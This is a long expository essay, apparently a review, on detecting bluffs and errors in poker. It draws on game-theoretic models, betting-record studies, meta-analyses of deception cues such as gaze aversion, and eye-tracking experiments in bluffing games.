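Finding out whether someone is bluffing can also cost something, as when a poker player has to call to see the cards. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models an observer who decides whether to pay for an inspection. In the best equilibrium for the observer, the cost of inspecting cancels out the value of what the inspections reveal, but the observer still benefits because the threat of inspection keeps some senders honest. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when the two sides want partly the same thing, even a small chance of detection can make complete honesty possible. Two players competing for a pot have no such common interest.

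The prediction that people will lie more to make up for detection has failed at least one direct test. In Samad's persuasion experiment, a device flagged some false messages, but senders lied no more often with the device than without it. Samad attributes this to people's dislike of lying. That dislike may matter less in poker, where bluffing is an accepted part of the game.

### Believing in a tell that does not exist

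In Holm's calculation, the signal does not have to be real. The sender lies more because they believe that the observer can detect lies and will act on that ability.

Holm illustrates this with a captured army officer who knows which of two towns, Redding or Blackburn, the army will attack. The captors convince the officer that they have a machine that usually exposes lies, and that they trust it. An officer who thinks the machine catches 90% of lies should lie 91% of the time. If the officer says Redding, the captors should defend Blackburn, and they will be right 91% of the time even without a machine.

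The same trick could work in poker, though with the opposite effect. Suppose someone persuades a player that their hands shake during 60% of their bluffs and 30% of their strong bets. If the player then cuts their bluffs to one bet in five, an opponent who has never seen any shaking can profit by folding to every pot-sized bet.

The trick stops working if the officer realises that the machine is a fake. The officer can then pretend to believe in it and tell the truth, expecting the captors to take the truth for a lie. Captors who suspect this should believe the officer, and an officer who expects that should lie after all. Holm says that this reasoning has no end, and that the trick works only with people who are rational "but not too smart".

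In practice, people stop reasoning about each other's reasoning at some point. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models a game in which some players reason fully and others do not. In many cases the fully rational players exploit the rest by misrepresenting their intentions, and are not fooled themselves. How far ahead to reason then depends on the opponent, since an expert may expect a trick that would fool a beginner.

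### Faking a tell

Bettors could not control any of the cues discussed so far. If a bettor can produce a cue at will, an observer who acts on it gives the bettor a reason to fake it.

Suppose the opponent calls pot-sized bets whenever the bettor sighs, and folds otherwise. A bettor with a strong hand wins the pot either way, but sighing also wins the opponent's call. If the bettor used to sigh with 60% of bluffs and 30% of strong hands, sighing with 60% of strong hands as well makes the sigh worthless to the opponent. If the bettor sighs with 90% of strong hands, the chance that a bet with a sigh is a bluff drops to 25%, and calling after a sigh loses a quarter of the pot on average.

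An opponent who notices will start folding to sighs, and then the bettor should sigh when bluffing. If a sigh does not itself affect what anyone wins or loses, and the players' interests are completely opposed, this ends in a "babbling" equilibrium, where sighs carry no information and the opponent ignores them. Players may take a long time to reach it, because even a showdown does not reveal whether a cue was fake. A player who trembles and then turns over a flush may have been acting or may have been excited about the hand.

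A cue can stay informative if faking it uses up resources. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, model an attacker who divides resources between two targets while a defender gets an imperfect signal of which is receiving more. Resources used to mislead the defender are mostly wasted if the defender ignores the signal, so the attacker is better off not faking it all the time, and the defender is right to give it some weight. Their main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. To suggest that the real landing would be at Calais, the Allies built a dummy army of inflatable tanks and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings began.

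When the signal in their model is noisy, the attacker always puts most resources into the real target and makes only a small feint. When the signal is very revealing, small feints fail, so the attacker sometimes makes no feint and sometimes puts more than half of the resources into a feint. Making an already revealing signal even more revealing can help the attacker, because it makes feinting easier. In poker, too, the tell that opponents trust most is the most worth faking, if the player can manage it. It is easier to sigh on purpose than to make one's heart pound or stop it from pounding.

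People can control their gaze fairly easily. Hausfeld, von Hesler and Goldlücke (2020), in *Strategic gaze*, had pairs of students play hide and seek with four boxes on a screen. The hider picked a box, and the seeker won by picking the same one. Seekers who saw recordings of hiders' gaze, made when nobody was watching, won more often than seekers who saw no recording. This advantage disappeared when hiders knew that the seeker could see their gaze live. Most hiders then looked around in a way that didn't reveal their choice, while some stared at one box to mislead the seeker. Hiders tended to do better when they chose a box other than the one their gaze emphasised.

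## Betting records: separating bluffs from errors over many hands

An observer who cannot trust a player's face can record the player's bets instead. A few hundred bets show how often the player bets weak hands and whether that rate makes sense. Researchers have studied such records from small laboratory games, where they can see every card, and from online poker, where some cards usually stay hidden.

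### Bluffing in the laboratory

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, recruited 34 people with experience of online poker and 42 students without it. They played a game with four cards, one ace and three kings, which works as follows:

1. The first player puts in one chip and the second player two, and each gets one card.
2. The first player folds or bets three more chips.
3. After a bet, the second player folds or adds two chips to call.
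4. After a call, both show their cards. An ace wins the pot of eight chips, and two kings split it.

Each pair played 200 hands, swapping seats after every hand. One of the two then won $50, with each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the chips. In equilibrium, players always bet or call with the ace, bet with a king half the time as first player, and call with a king three-quarters of the time as second player.

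| | Bets with a king | Calls with a king |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Students | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The game had only two kinds of card, which made a king hard to misread, so nearly all the bets with kings must have been bluffs. The clearest errors were folds with the ace, which cannot lose. No poker player folded an ace, but four students folded a total of nine, six of them in the first half of the match.

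Both groups bluffed more than the equilibrium rate, but whether that was a mistake depends on how their opponents played. If the second player calls with a fraction c of the kings they hold, a bluff earns 1 − 4c/3 chips more than folding. At the poker players' calling rate, the average bluff gained about 0.01 of a chip, so their extra bluffs did not lose them chips. At the students' calling rate, it lost about 0.05 of a chip.

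The poker players' more expensive mistake was folding about a quarter of their kings. That is almost exactly the equilibrium rate, but their opponents bluffed too often for it to be the right response. Against someone who bets 65.6% of kings, calling with a king gains about 0.27 of a chip on average, so they should have called every time.

Individual betting rates also varied widely around these averages. In the first 100 hands, 18 of the 34 poker players and 30 of the 42 students bet their kings at a rate significantly different from one half. Chance alone would produce about two such players in each group. Three students bet every king they were dealt. The students' overall rate fell from 72.5% in the first half to 65.3% in the second, while the poker players stayed at about 65.5% throughout.

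Sixteen of the poker players also supplied records of their online games. Those who put money into more pots online tended to bluff more in the experiment. Van Essen and Wooders point out that this difference made little sense, because the new game had the same equilibrium for everyone. A player can therefore bluff deliberately every time but at a rate set mostly by habit.

In an earlier experiment, *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, Rapoport and colleagues (1997) had 30 pairs play three small poker games in which one player had information that the other lacked. The informed players bluffed less often than in equilibrium, and the uninformed players called too often. So there is no standard human bluffing rate, and an observer has to estimate a base rate for the particular game and, if possible, the particular player.

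### Errors that depend on their cost

Some of these departures from equilibrium could be ordinary mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium is a model in which people make errors, but make cheap ones more often than expensive ones. Each player also allows for the errors of the others. For a choice between two actions, the usual version is:

chance of choosing the worse action = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × cost))

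The cost is how much less the worse action earns on average, and λ measures how careful the player is. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and when it is very large, the player hardly ever makes a mistake. When λ is 5, the player makes a mistake 38% of the time if it costs a tenth of a chip, and 0.7% of the time if it costs a whole chip.

Van Essen and Wooders applied this model to their game, assuming that nobody makes errors with an ace. Solving their equations for a few values of λ gives these rates:

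| | Bets with a king | Calls with a king |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 3 | 61% | 64% |
| λ = 10 | 55% | 73% |
| No errors (equilibrium) | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, observed | 66% | 74% |

Errors can explain some extra bluffing, because callers who make mistakes fold too many kings, which makes bluffing profitable. But the model never predicts a bluffing rate much above 60%, and it predicts that rate only when people call much less than they did. Van Essen and Wooders also considered whether people especially dislike calling and losing to an ace. To explain the bluffing, that dislike would have to be worth 0.6 of a chip, or about 15 cents, which they think is implausibly large.

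To identify errors with this model, an observer needs to know the cards and what each choice would have earned, and has to assume that costlier errors are rarer. That assumption is reasonable for bad judgement but not for misread cards, because a player who takes the seven of hearts for a spade thinks going all-in is right, however much it costs. If a player makes expensive mistakes about as often as cheap ones, misreadings or slips are a better explanation than poor judgement.

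The model is least useful for judging bluffs. In Kuhn's game, betting and checking the jack earn the same at equilibrium, so the model can't identify either as an error.

### Bluffing more against some opponents

A player's bluffing rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the cards. Palomäki, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?*, recruited 502 people through online poker forums and gave each four simulated hands of no-limit hold'em. In each hand, the participant reached the river with weak cards and one opponent left, and had to bet or check. Computer-generated faces represented the opponents. Some participants faced four women, some four men, and some two of each, but the hands were otherwise identical.

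Participants bluffed 49.2% of the time at the all-female tables and 43.1% at the all-male ones. Most denied that their opponents' gender had influenced them, and the average answer was 1.4 on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7.

A difference of six percentage points can matter to an opponent. The researchers assume that players in this position have a strong hand half the time and always bet it. Bluffs would then make up about 30% of bets at the all-male tables and 33% at the all-female ones. With the average pot of $302 and bets of about $211, an opponent who calls breaks even if 29% of bets are bluffs. Each call would gain about $7 on average at the all-male tables and $28 at the all-female ones.

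The money was imaginary and each person made only four decisions, so the effect may differ in real games. Schlicht, Shimojo and colleagues (2010) also report in *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces* that an opponent's face affects how people bet.

After each bet in the avatar experiment, the participant also said whether it had been a bluff, and the answer was yes for 97% of bets. Asking is the simplest way to separate bluffs from errors, and it works in an experiment because the participant has no reason to hide the answer. In a real game, a player may hide it in order to bluff the same opponent again.

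### What online records reveal about experts

Online poker provides much longer records, but they omit most of the cards. In *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, Frey, Williams and Albino (2016) analysed 1.75 million two-player hands of no-limit hold'em played on PokerStars over about three weeks in 2009. According to UConn Today's *Poker Has a ‘Tell’ About Strategic Thinkers*, the published study covered more than 35,000 people who had each played at least 100 hands. Frey and colleagues compared the 10 to 15% of players who made a profit with the worse-performing half of the rest.

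They classified each action by the player and the opponent as no bet, a small bet or a large bet, and the player's cards as weak, strong or never shown. Then they measured how much the cards and the opponent's bets revealed about what the player would do, and whether that information was available from only one of the two, from either one, or only from both together.

A player who raises every small bet and calls every large one can be predicted from the opponent's bet alone. A second player raises small bets with weak cards and large bets with strong cards, and calls otherwise. If weak and strong cards are equally common, this player raises half the time whatever the size of the bet. Bet size alone therefore doesn't help the opponent predict a raise, but anyone who could also see the player's cards would predict every one.

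The profitable players were more like the second player. Together, the cards and the opponent's bets predicted their actions about as well as the losing players' actions. But for the profitable players, more of the information came from the combination and less from the opponent's bets alone. Frey compares this to encryption, with the hidden cards as the key: "As long as their cards are private, their behavior is encrypted" (Nikos-Rose, 2018, *Success is not just how you play your cards*).

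Missing cards weaken this result. The record omits the player's cards in about 85% of cases, and whether it includes them depends partly on the betting, since a player who folds does not show their cards. When Frey and colleagues used only hands with visible cards, the difference between profitable and losing players was small and appeared only for large bets. Luck also weakens the result, because 100 hands are far too few to tell a skilled player from a lucky one.

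The study also did not separate bluffs from other bets with weak hands. "Weak" meant the lower half of the hands that players showed, usually a low pair or worse, regardless of cards still to come. Such a bet could be a bluff, a misreading, or a reasonable bet by someone who needed one more card for a flush.

*Blind Stealing* gives a small example of how hidden cards conceal patterns. The poker players' choices differed significantly from a random sequence when Van Essen and Wooders looked only at hands in which the first player held a king, but not when they ignored the cards, as an opponent would have to.

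### How many revealed bets are enough

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a player bluffs with a third of their pot-sized bets, as in equilibrium, or with half of them. The number of revealed bets needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is one-third and p₁ is one-half. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a player who really does bluff half the time. The answer is about 65 bets. To detect a player who bluffs with 40% of bets instead of a third, the observer would need about 400.

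It can take a long time to see 65 revealed bets. If the player makes a pot-sized bet on the river in one hand out of 20, and opponents call half of those bets, it takes about 2,600 hands.

Even then, the observer learns only how often the bets are weak, and not how many of the weak ones were bluffs.

### Why revealed hands are a biased sample

The calculation assumes that the revealed bets are typical of all the player's bets, but they may not be, because opponents choose which bets to call. Suppose a player makes 300 pot-sized bets, 100 as bluffs and 200 with strong hands.

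| What opponents call | Bluffs revealed | Strong hands revealed | Apparent share of bluffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all bets | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 60% of bluffs and 30% of strong hands | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 30% of bluffs and 60% of strong hands | 30 | 120 | 20% |

Opponents with a useful tell might produce the results in the second row, and a player who picks good moments to bluff might produce those in the third. The player bluffs equally often in all three rows. Collecting more hands only makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

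Players who lose a showdown can also distort the record because, as Frey and colleagues note, in many games they may throw their cards away without showing them. A bluffer whose bet is called usually knows the hand has lost, and so has good reason to do this. Someone who has mistaken a weak hand for a flush expects to win and will turn it over. Errors may therefore be overrepresented among the weak hands that appear in the record.

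A poker site can avoid this bias by using a log that includes every player's cards, as Hope and colleagues did. An ordinary player can reduce the bias by calling at random. Against an equilibrium bettor, calling with a hand that beats only bluffs costs nothing on average, so the player can decide each call by a coin toss and get a fair sample of the bettor's hands.

### Learning from hands that nobody shows

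Even a hand that ends without a showdown provides some evidence. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, work first presented in 2005, developed a way to use it. The observer starts with a set of strategies the opponent might be following and a probability for each. After every hand, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the strategies that made the opponent's actions more likely:

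new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × chance of the observed actions under that strategy

If the opponent shows their cards, the observer uses the chance that the opponent would take those actions with those cards. If the cards stay hidden, the observer adds up the chances for every hand the opponent could have held.

In the earlier example from Kuhn's game, the observer holds the queen and faces either an equilibrium player, who bets every king and a third of jacks, or a novice, who bets everything. Suppose this time that the two are equally likely. If the opponent bets and the observer folds, the chance that the opponent is a novice rises from 50% to 60%, because a novice always bets and the equilibrium player bets only two-thirds of the time. If the observer calls and sees a jack, the chance rises to 75%. If the observer sees a king, it stays at 50%. *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley,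 Urbancic and Walker, 2008) uses a similarly small game to teach bluffing and Bayes' rule in the classroom.

Southey and colleagues tested the method in matches of 200 hands between computer programs. One game was Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. At the start of each match, the Bayesian programs drew 1,000 candidate strategies at random. They won more than a program that relied only on counts of past actions, as long as the opponent's strategy came from the same distribution as the candidates. The researchers describe this as the best possible case for their method. In Texas hold'em, the advantage was slight and appeared only late in the match.

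Against an equilibrium opponent, the programs settled on a single candidate strategy in fewer than 20 hands. They had become confident in the best of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates, which were very unlikely to include the equilibrium strategy itself.

The program that relied on counts had a different problem. After a few lost showdowns, it could estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold every time, so no showdown would reveal the bluffs that would have corrected the estimate. Human players can do the same after losing a few expensive calls.

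The method assumes the opponent never changes strategy, which Southey and colleagues admit is unrealistic. For Texas hold'em, they also needed an expert to describe possible opponents with a few numbers, such as how often they bluff compared with the theoretical optimum. None of these numbers represents how often a player misreads the cards, so the program would count a misread hand as a bluff.

Betting records can separate bluffs from errors only if the candidate player types include both bluffers and players who misread their cards, and the two types bet differently in some situations. Someone who confuses hearts with spades, for example, should make strange bets mainly when a flush is possible. A sensible bluffer should bluff less against an opponent who starts calling every bet, while a player who misreads cards will keep misreading them. An observer who is playing could test this by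 calling more often for a while. The test is not conclusive, because some people bluff out of habit and do not adapt either.

### Decision time

An opponent can also time each decision. Palomäki and colleagues state in their review of poker expertise that the time a player takes can reveal information about the player's strategy, but they cite no measurements of how much.

The time a player takes to bet is probably only a weak cue. People usually take longer over close decisions, so a long pause may mean that the player found the choice difficult, which could happen with a bluff or with a value bet on a middling hand. A player who thinks they have a flush has an easy decision, and may bet just as quickly whether the flush is real or misread. Online, the delay may have nothing to do with the hand, since some people play as many as 24 tables at once.

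Suppose a player takes an average of 8 seconds to bluff and 6 seconds to bet a strong hand, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds for both. The difference has an effect size of 0.4, and an observer would need to time about 100 revealed bluffs and 100 revealed strong hands to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The player could remove the cue long before then by counting to ten before every bet.

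## Experiments on lying: gaze aversion and other cues

Psychologists can observe many lies quickly in experiments by asking people to lie, while a poker player may wait years to see 100 of an opponent's bluffs. These experiments have examined more than 150 possible cues, mostly with students in interviews rather than card players. The results are the main evidence on whether liars look away and whether any other behaviour is a better guide to lying.

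### How a cue experiment works

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers assign each participant to lie or to tell the truth, usually at random. The subject may be an opinion, a feeling or something the participant has just done.
2. The participant speaks, often to an interviewer, while a camera records.
3. Coders who do not know who lied count or rate the behaviour, such as seconds spent looking away or the number of details in a story.
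4. The researchers compare the two groups' averages and express the difference as an effect size d.

Suppose that truth-tellers look away for an average of 20 seconds in each minute and liars for 23, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.3.

This design excludes mistakes. Participants know the truth about their own opinions and actions, so a false statement is almost certainly a lie. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) explicitly limit deception to acts meant to give someone a belief that the deceiver considers false. They left out studies of false memories unless the participants were consciously lying.

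The experiments therefore compare liars with people who are honest and correct. No participant was honestly mistaken, like the player who takes the seven of hearts for a spade, so the experiments have not tested whether that player would behave like a truth-teller.

### What the cues are worth

The meta-analysis *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from many studies. Many of the behaviours had only a weak link with lying, or no detectable link. The median effect size, ignoring direction, was 0.10.

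Gaze was an even weaker cue, with an effect size of 0.01 for eye contact and 0.03 for gaze aversion. With the standard deviation of 10 seconds from the example above, liars would look away about a third of a second longer per minute, which nobody across a table could notice.

Vrij and colleagues later picked out the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined, and found that 14 differed reliably between liars and truth-tellers (cited in Matsumoto and Wilson, 2023, *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*). The largest difference, 0.55, was in verbal and vocal immediacy, meaning how direct and personally involved a speaker sounds. The smallest, 0.12, was in how pleasant the face looked. Of the 35 cues that were at least partly nonverbal, 25 showed no relationship with lying.

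The table applies some of these figures to poker. The method is the same as in the earlier gaze calculation, as is the assumption that a third of a player's pot-sized bets are bluffs.

| Cue | Liars compared with truth-tellers | d | Chance of a bluff after the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye contact | Almost the same | 0.01 | 33.5% |
| Gaze aversion | Almost the same | 0.03 | 33.9% |
| Nervousness and tension | More | 0.27 | 38% |
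| Detail | Less | 0.30 | 39% |
| Verbal and vocal immediacy | Less | 0.55 | 44% |

The two strongest cues in the table depend on speech, so they don't help against someone who bets in silence. Nervousness is visible, but it is an overall impression rather than a single movement an observer could count.

Sporer and Schwandt's 2007 meta-analysis covered only head and body movements. Liars nodded slightly less than truth-tellers and moved their hands, feet and legs less. Most of the other behaviours, including gaze, had no reliable link with lying. The size or direction of the effects also varied with conditions called moderators, which included how motivated the participants were, whether they had time to prepare, and how the researchers defined each behaviour.

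### Why gaze aversion is a poor cue

People look away to think, so a liar may do it while inventing a story and a truth-teller while trying to remember which day they flew home. Shy people also look away from strangers, whether or not they are lying.

Fear does not separate liars from truth-tellers well either. Patterson and colleagues, quoted by Matsumoto and Wilson, point out that honest people may be tense because they fear an accusation, resent the suspicion or dislike being put on the spot. In a police interview, both liars and truth-tellers badly want to be believed. Hartwig and Bond also describe Vrij's idea that a stressful situation can affect both groups so much that it hides any difference between them.

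Liars can also look at the other person on purpose. In *Windows to the Soul?*, Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2012) studied 338 passengers at an international airport who lied or told the truth about their upcoming trip. The researchers expected liars to be less likely to assume they would be believed, and so to watch the interviewer for signs of whether the story was working. Liars did make more deliberate eye contact than truth-tellers, but the two groups looked away for about the same amount of time. This is only one experiment, and judging whether eye contact is deliberate is more subjective than timing it.

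An average close to zero could also result from differences that cancel out. Suppose half of all liars look away for five seconds a minute more than when they are honest, and the other half for five seconds less. The average would not change, but gaze would be a useful cue for anyone who knew which kind of liar they were facing.

Someone who plays with the same people every week might learn any personal tells they have. Most of the experiments could not detect such tells, because in the typical study that Hartwig and Bond found, each participant gave only one message, either a lie or a truth. These experiments therefore leave open whether personal tells exist.

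### Doubts about the small effects

Even the modest figures for the better cues may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) examined the published data and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which use a computer to generate many imaginary results and see what patterns chance can produce. Luke concluded that many of the estimates may be greatly inflated because journals may prefer positive results (publication bias), many cues have only a few estimates, and most studies are too small to detect a weak effect reliably (low power).

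If journals publish only statistically significant results, a weak cue can look strong. Suppose a cue has a true effect size of 0.1, and a study compares 32 liars with 32 truth-tellers, which is about the average size in Hartwig and Bond's collection. The measured effect has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of such studies would reach that threshold, and all of those would report an effect at least five times too large. Roughly one in eight of those significant results would also be in the wrong direction. A study would need about 1,570 liars and 1,570 truth-tellers to have an 80% chance of detecting the real effect.

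Luke says that nobody can tell from the present literature whether any particular effect is real or a false positive. This is a problem for the results on nervousness, detail and immediacy, but much less of one for the result on gaze, because inflated effect sizes make weak cues look strong, and gaze already looked weak.

Bond, Levine and Hartwig reported in 2015 that the longer researchers have studied a cue, the smaller its average effect tends to be. They call this a decline effect. One would expect it if a lucky first result attracts attention and later studies fail to match it. It is a reason to distrust any new cue that appears much stronger than the old ones.

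A survey of active deception researchers, in which 50 of the 122 people invited took part, found that they agree on little. More than 80% said that liars and truth-tellers do not differ in gaze aversion, the only one of eight cues on which agreement reached 80%. Around 70% said that liars give fewer details, and nearly as many said that liars are no more nervous than truth-tellers.

Those last two opinions are hard to reconcile with DePaulo and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which the effect sizes for detail and nervousness are almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.27, and the estimates are about equally precise. The respondents may have been thinking of more recent work on speech. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how liars behave, and the case against gaze aversion rests mainly on the measurements. Levine (2018) is more critical of the theories than most of the respondents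 were, and argues that the accumulated data contradict essential parts of every major theory of why cues should exist.

### Do several cues together work better?

Matsumoto and Wilson think that the field has given up on nonverbal behaviour too soon. They mainly object that the 2003 meta-analysis tested each behaviour separately, whereas people express themselves through face, voice and body at once. One liar's fear may show in the face and another's in the voice. Each cue would then predict lying poorly on its own, but an observer who checked for both might catch both liars.

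They cite striking results from studies whose cues the meta-analysis had examined one at a time. Fiedler and Walka (1993) found a multiple correlation of 0.83 between seven kinds of nonverbal behaviour and lying. A multiple correlation, R, measures how closely a weighted combination of cues matches the facts, and runs from 0 to 1. Pennebaker and Chew (1985) classified 85% of statements correctly.

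The best overall estimate comes from Hartwig and Bond, who pooled 144 groups of participants from 125 reports. The groups included about 9,400 people and 26,866 messages, and each analysis used between 10 and 11 cues on average. The multiple correlation (R) between the cues and whether a message was a lie averaged 0.52.

That figure flatters the method, because the analysts already knew who had lied and chose the weights that fitted best. With enough cues, this produces a respectable result from nothing. In a study of 64 people with ten cues that had no connection with lying, R would typically come out at about 0.4. Hartwig and Bond therefore estimated how well an equation based on one set of messages would do with a new set, and R fell to 0.42. This can be converted into an effect size:

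d = 2R / √(1 − R²) = 0.84 / 0.91 = 0.93

An effect of that size corresponds to 67.86% accuracy when half of the messages are lies, far better than any single cue in the table.

At a poker table, a combined cue this strong would raise the chance that a pot-sized bet was a bluff from 33% to 51%, so a call would gain about half the pot on average. The cue is valuable because it shows which bets to call, even though an observer using it would be right only about 68% of the time, compared with 67% for one who said "strong hand" every time.

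Much of the predictive power may come from one cue. In the 114 groups where Hartwig and Bond could compare them, the strongest single cue had an average correlation with lying of 0.43, and all the cues together had one of 0.52. Both figures are too high, the first because the strongest of ten cues was picked afterwards and may owe some of its correlation to chance. With 64 people and ten cues unrelated to lying, the strongest would typically show a correlation of about 0.23. The evidence therefore favours combining cues, but it is hard to say how much this helps.

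Matsumoto and Wilson exaggerate when they describe this meta-analysis as a study of clusters of nonverbal behaviour. On average, only about 20% of the cues were visible behaviour and another 11% were vocal. About 48% concerned the content of speech, and most of the rest concerned written words or general impressions. In their favour, groups with a larger share of visible cues did not give significantly worse predictions. But the studies compared differed in many other ways, and the result does not show that visible behaviour alone would reach 68%.

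They accept part of the statistical criticism in a footnote, where they say that adding predictors always makes a model fit better and that results tuned to one set of data may not hold up in another. That warning applies to the 0.83 and the 85% more than to most results.

Both authors list an affiliation with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading nonverbal behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Readers can still check their criticisms of the older studies independently.

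### Stakes and facial expressions

Matsumoto and Wilson's other main objection is that most of the older experiments gave participants little reason to care whether anyone believed them. They quote Frank and Svetieva on DePaulo and colleagues' comparison of studies with high and low motivation. Among highly motivated participants, the effect size was 0.35 for nervousness and 0.59 for a higher voice. Neither effect differed reliably from zero among participants with little motivation.

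But DePaulo and colleagues also found that motivation made more difference when the lie affected how people saw themselves than when they stood to gain money. This makes the result harder to apply to poker, where players bluff to win money, although a proud player may have both motives.

Hartwig and Bond found no such pattern for combinations of cues. R was 0.55 with high motivation, 0.48 with moderate motivation and 0.54 with none, and the differences were not significant. Most of the highly motivated liars were covering up a crime, so the stakes were real. But there were only 16 groups of them, too few to rule out a modest effect.

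Both findings can be true. High stakes might make some cues stronger and others weaker, or change which behaviours matter, without much changing the overall chance of detection. Hartwig and Bond raise the possibility that liars show different cues under pressure, but their analysis did not cover it.

Matsumoto and Wilson also defend facial expressions as cues to lying. They fairly criticise the 2003 meta-analysis for covering cues such as raised eyebrows and undifferentiated smiles but not testing whether recognised expressions of emotion separated liars from truth-tellers. They cite five later studies in which such expressions did differ, including one of people making televised pleas for missing relatives. But Matsumoto was an author of two of these studies, and ten Brinke and Porter's research group produced the other three.

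The evidence is weaker for microexpressions, which last only a fraction of a second. Critics sometimes cite the 2003 meta-analysis against them, but when it was published, no peer-reviewed study had tested them as a sign of lying. The first tests gave mixed results, and in one, only 2% of expressions were microexpressions. In a later study of short checkpoint interviews, Matsumoto and Hwang tried cutoffs of up to half a second and found that expressions shorter than a fifth of a second were very rare. About three-quarters of the researchers in the survey said microexpressions had little or no scientific support as an explanation of cues to lying.

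Truth-tellers in these experiments were often emotional too. Matsumoto and Hwang asked participants in two mock-crime experiments how they felt, and both liars and truth-tellers reported stronger emotions than usual. The groups differed in one experiment but not in the other. Matsumoto and Wilson reply that stress shared by both groups cannot explain a difference in their behaviour. That is right as a point about experimental design, but if many truth-tellers are also afraid, a frightened face gives an observer only weak evidence of a lie.

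### From interviews to card games

Truthful and lying suspects both try to look truthful in an interview, but a poker player with a strong hand usually wants the opponent to suspect a bluff and call. If players believe that bluffers look away, one with a strong hand has a reason to look away and a bluffer has a reason to stare. Bluffers could therefore make the same deliberate eye contact that Mann and colleagues saw in liars, but an opponent could not safely treat its absence as a sign of strength.

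Poker players also have less reason to feel guilty, because bluffing is part of the game, everyone at the table expects it, and the same player may do it several times in an evening. Explanations that attribute cues to shame or guilt should therefore apply less well to poker players than to police suspects. A bluffer may still fear losing a large pot, but a player with a good hand may fear losing it too.

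Bluffing may take less mental effort than lying in an interview. Someone with a false alibi has to invent details, remember them and keep them consistent under questioning, whereas a bluffer in poker only has to bet. Choosing a good moment and a believable amount takes thought, but so does deciding how much to bet with a strong hand. In bridge, a player making a psychic call has even less to invent, because the rules limit the call to a few fixed words.

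However, poker lets an observer compare people with themselves, which most of these experiments do not. A regular opponent bluffs on some hands and bets honestly on others, so differences between people in shyness or restlessness matter less. Matsumoto and Wilson recommend the same kind of comparison for experiments on lying.

To build an equation like those in Hartwig and Bond's collection, though, the observer would need to record several cues on every bet and learn which bets were bluffs. At the rate in the earlier example, it takes about 2,600 hands to see 65 revealed bets from one player, and only some of those will be bluffs. With ten cues and so few examples, the observer could easily find a convincing pattern that was due to chance. They would also need to keep mistakes out of the list of bluffs, or the real cues might seem weaker than they are.

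Players sometimes talk during a hand, as Farha did when he asked whether Moneymaker had missed his flush. A long answer would have given Farha cues closer to those in an interview, such as how detailed it was and how direct it sounded. But a poker player can ignore a question without seeming odd, whereas a suspect who refuses to say where they were last night may look guilty.

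## Cameras and sensors in bluffing games

Some researchers have filmed people playing bluffing games, or fitted them with eye trackers and heart monitors. These recordings are closer to real card play than interviews are, and they can capture changes too small or quick for an opponent to notice. The results on gaze conflict, partly because players in different games use their eyes for different purposes. Software trained on such recordings has sometimes scored well, but it usually does much worse with new people and settings.

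### Pretending to lie

In the Joker Game, players take unseen cards from each other's hands and discard matching pairs, and whoever is left holding the joker loses. An experiment published in 2023 used only the end of the game. Each of 40 students at Fudan University in Shanghai held two cards, one of them the joker, and faced a camera as if an opponent had reached for a card and asked whether it was safe. The student always answered "safe", but in three different situations:

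- **Plain truth:** the card is safe, and the student wants the opponent to believe it.
- **Ordinary lie:** the card is the joker, and the student wants the opponent to think it is safe.
- **Double bluff:** the card is safe, but the student wants the opponent to suspect a lie and take the joker instead.

Software measured 25 features of each face, including the direction of gaze. Only two differed between the ordinary lie and the plain truth. Liars turned down the corners of their mouths more and raised their chins more. With 25 measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such difference, so this is weak evidence. However, DePaulo and colleagues' meta-analysis also linked raised chins with lying.

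The double bluff changed 13 features. Students looked away more, tightened their eyelids and pressed their lips together. They did not look away more when they were really lying, so they seem to have been acting out their idea of how a liar looks. Their pupil size, which people cannot easily control, stayed about the same.

A poker player who has a strong hand and wants a call has the same reason to fake a tell. If poker players behave like these students, someone who makes a show of looking away is more likely to have a strong hand than a weak one. But the students had time to plan their expressions and no opponent in front of them, so they may have put on more of an act than people do in a real game. The researchers also did not test whether the performances fooled anyone.

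### Lying by choice and lying on request

Players of Liar's Dice decide for themselves when to lie. In *Liar's Dice*, Foucher and Huckauf tracked players' eyes during a two-player version of the game. The bidder rolls dice and announces a result, truthfully or not. The challenger can contest the bid, which ends the round, or accept it, roll new dice and make a higher bid. In one experiment, 36 people played against a computer, and in another, 42 people played against each other.

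Liars took longer to respond in both experiments and made fewer, longer fixations, which are pauses in which the eyes rest on one point. Against a human opponent, they also blinked less and looked less at the other player's face.

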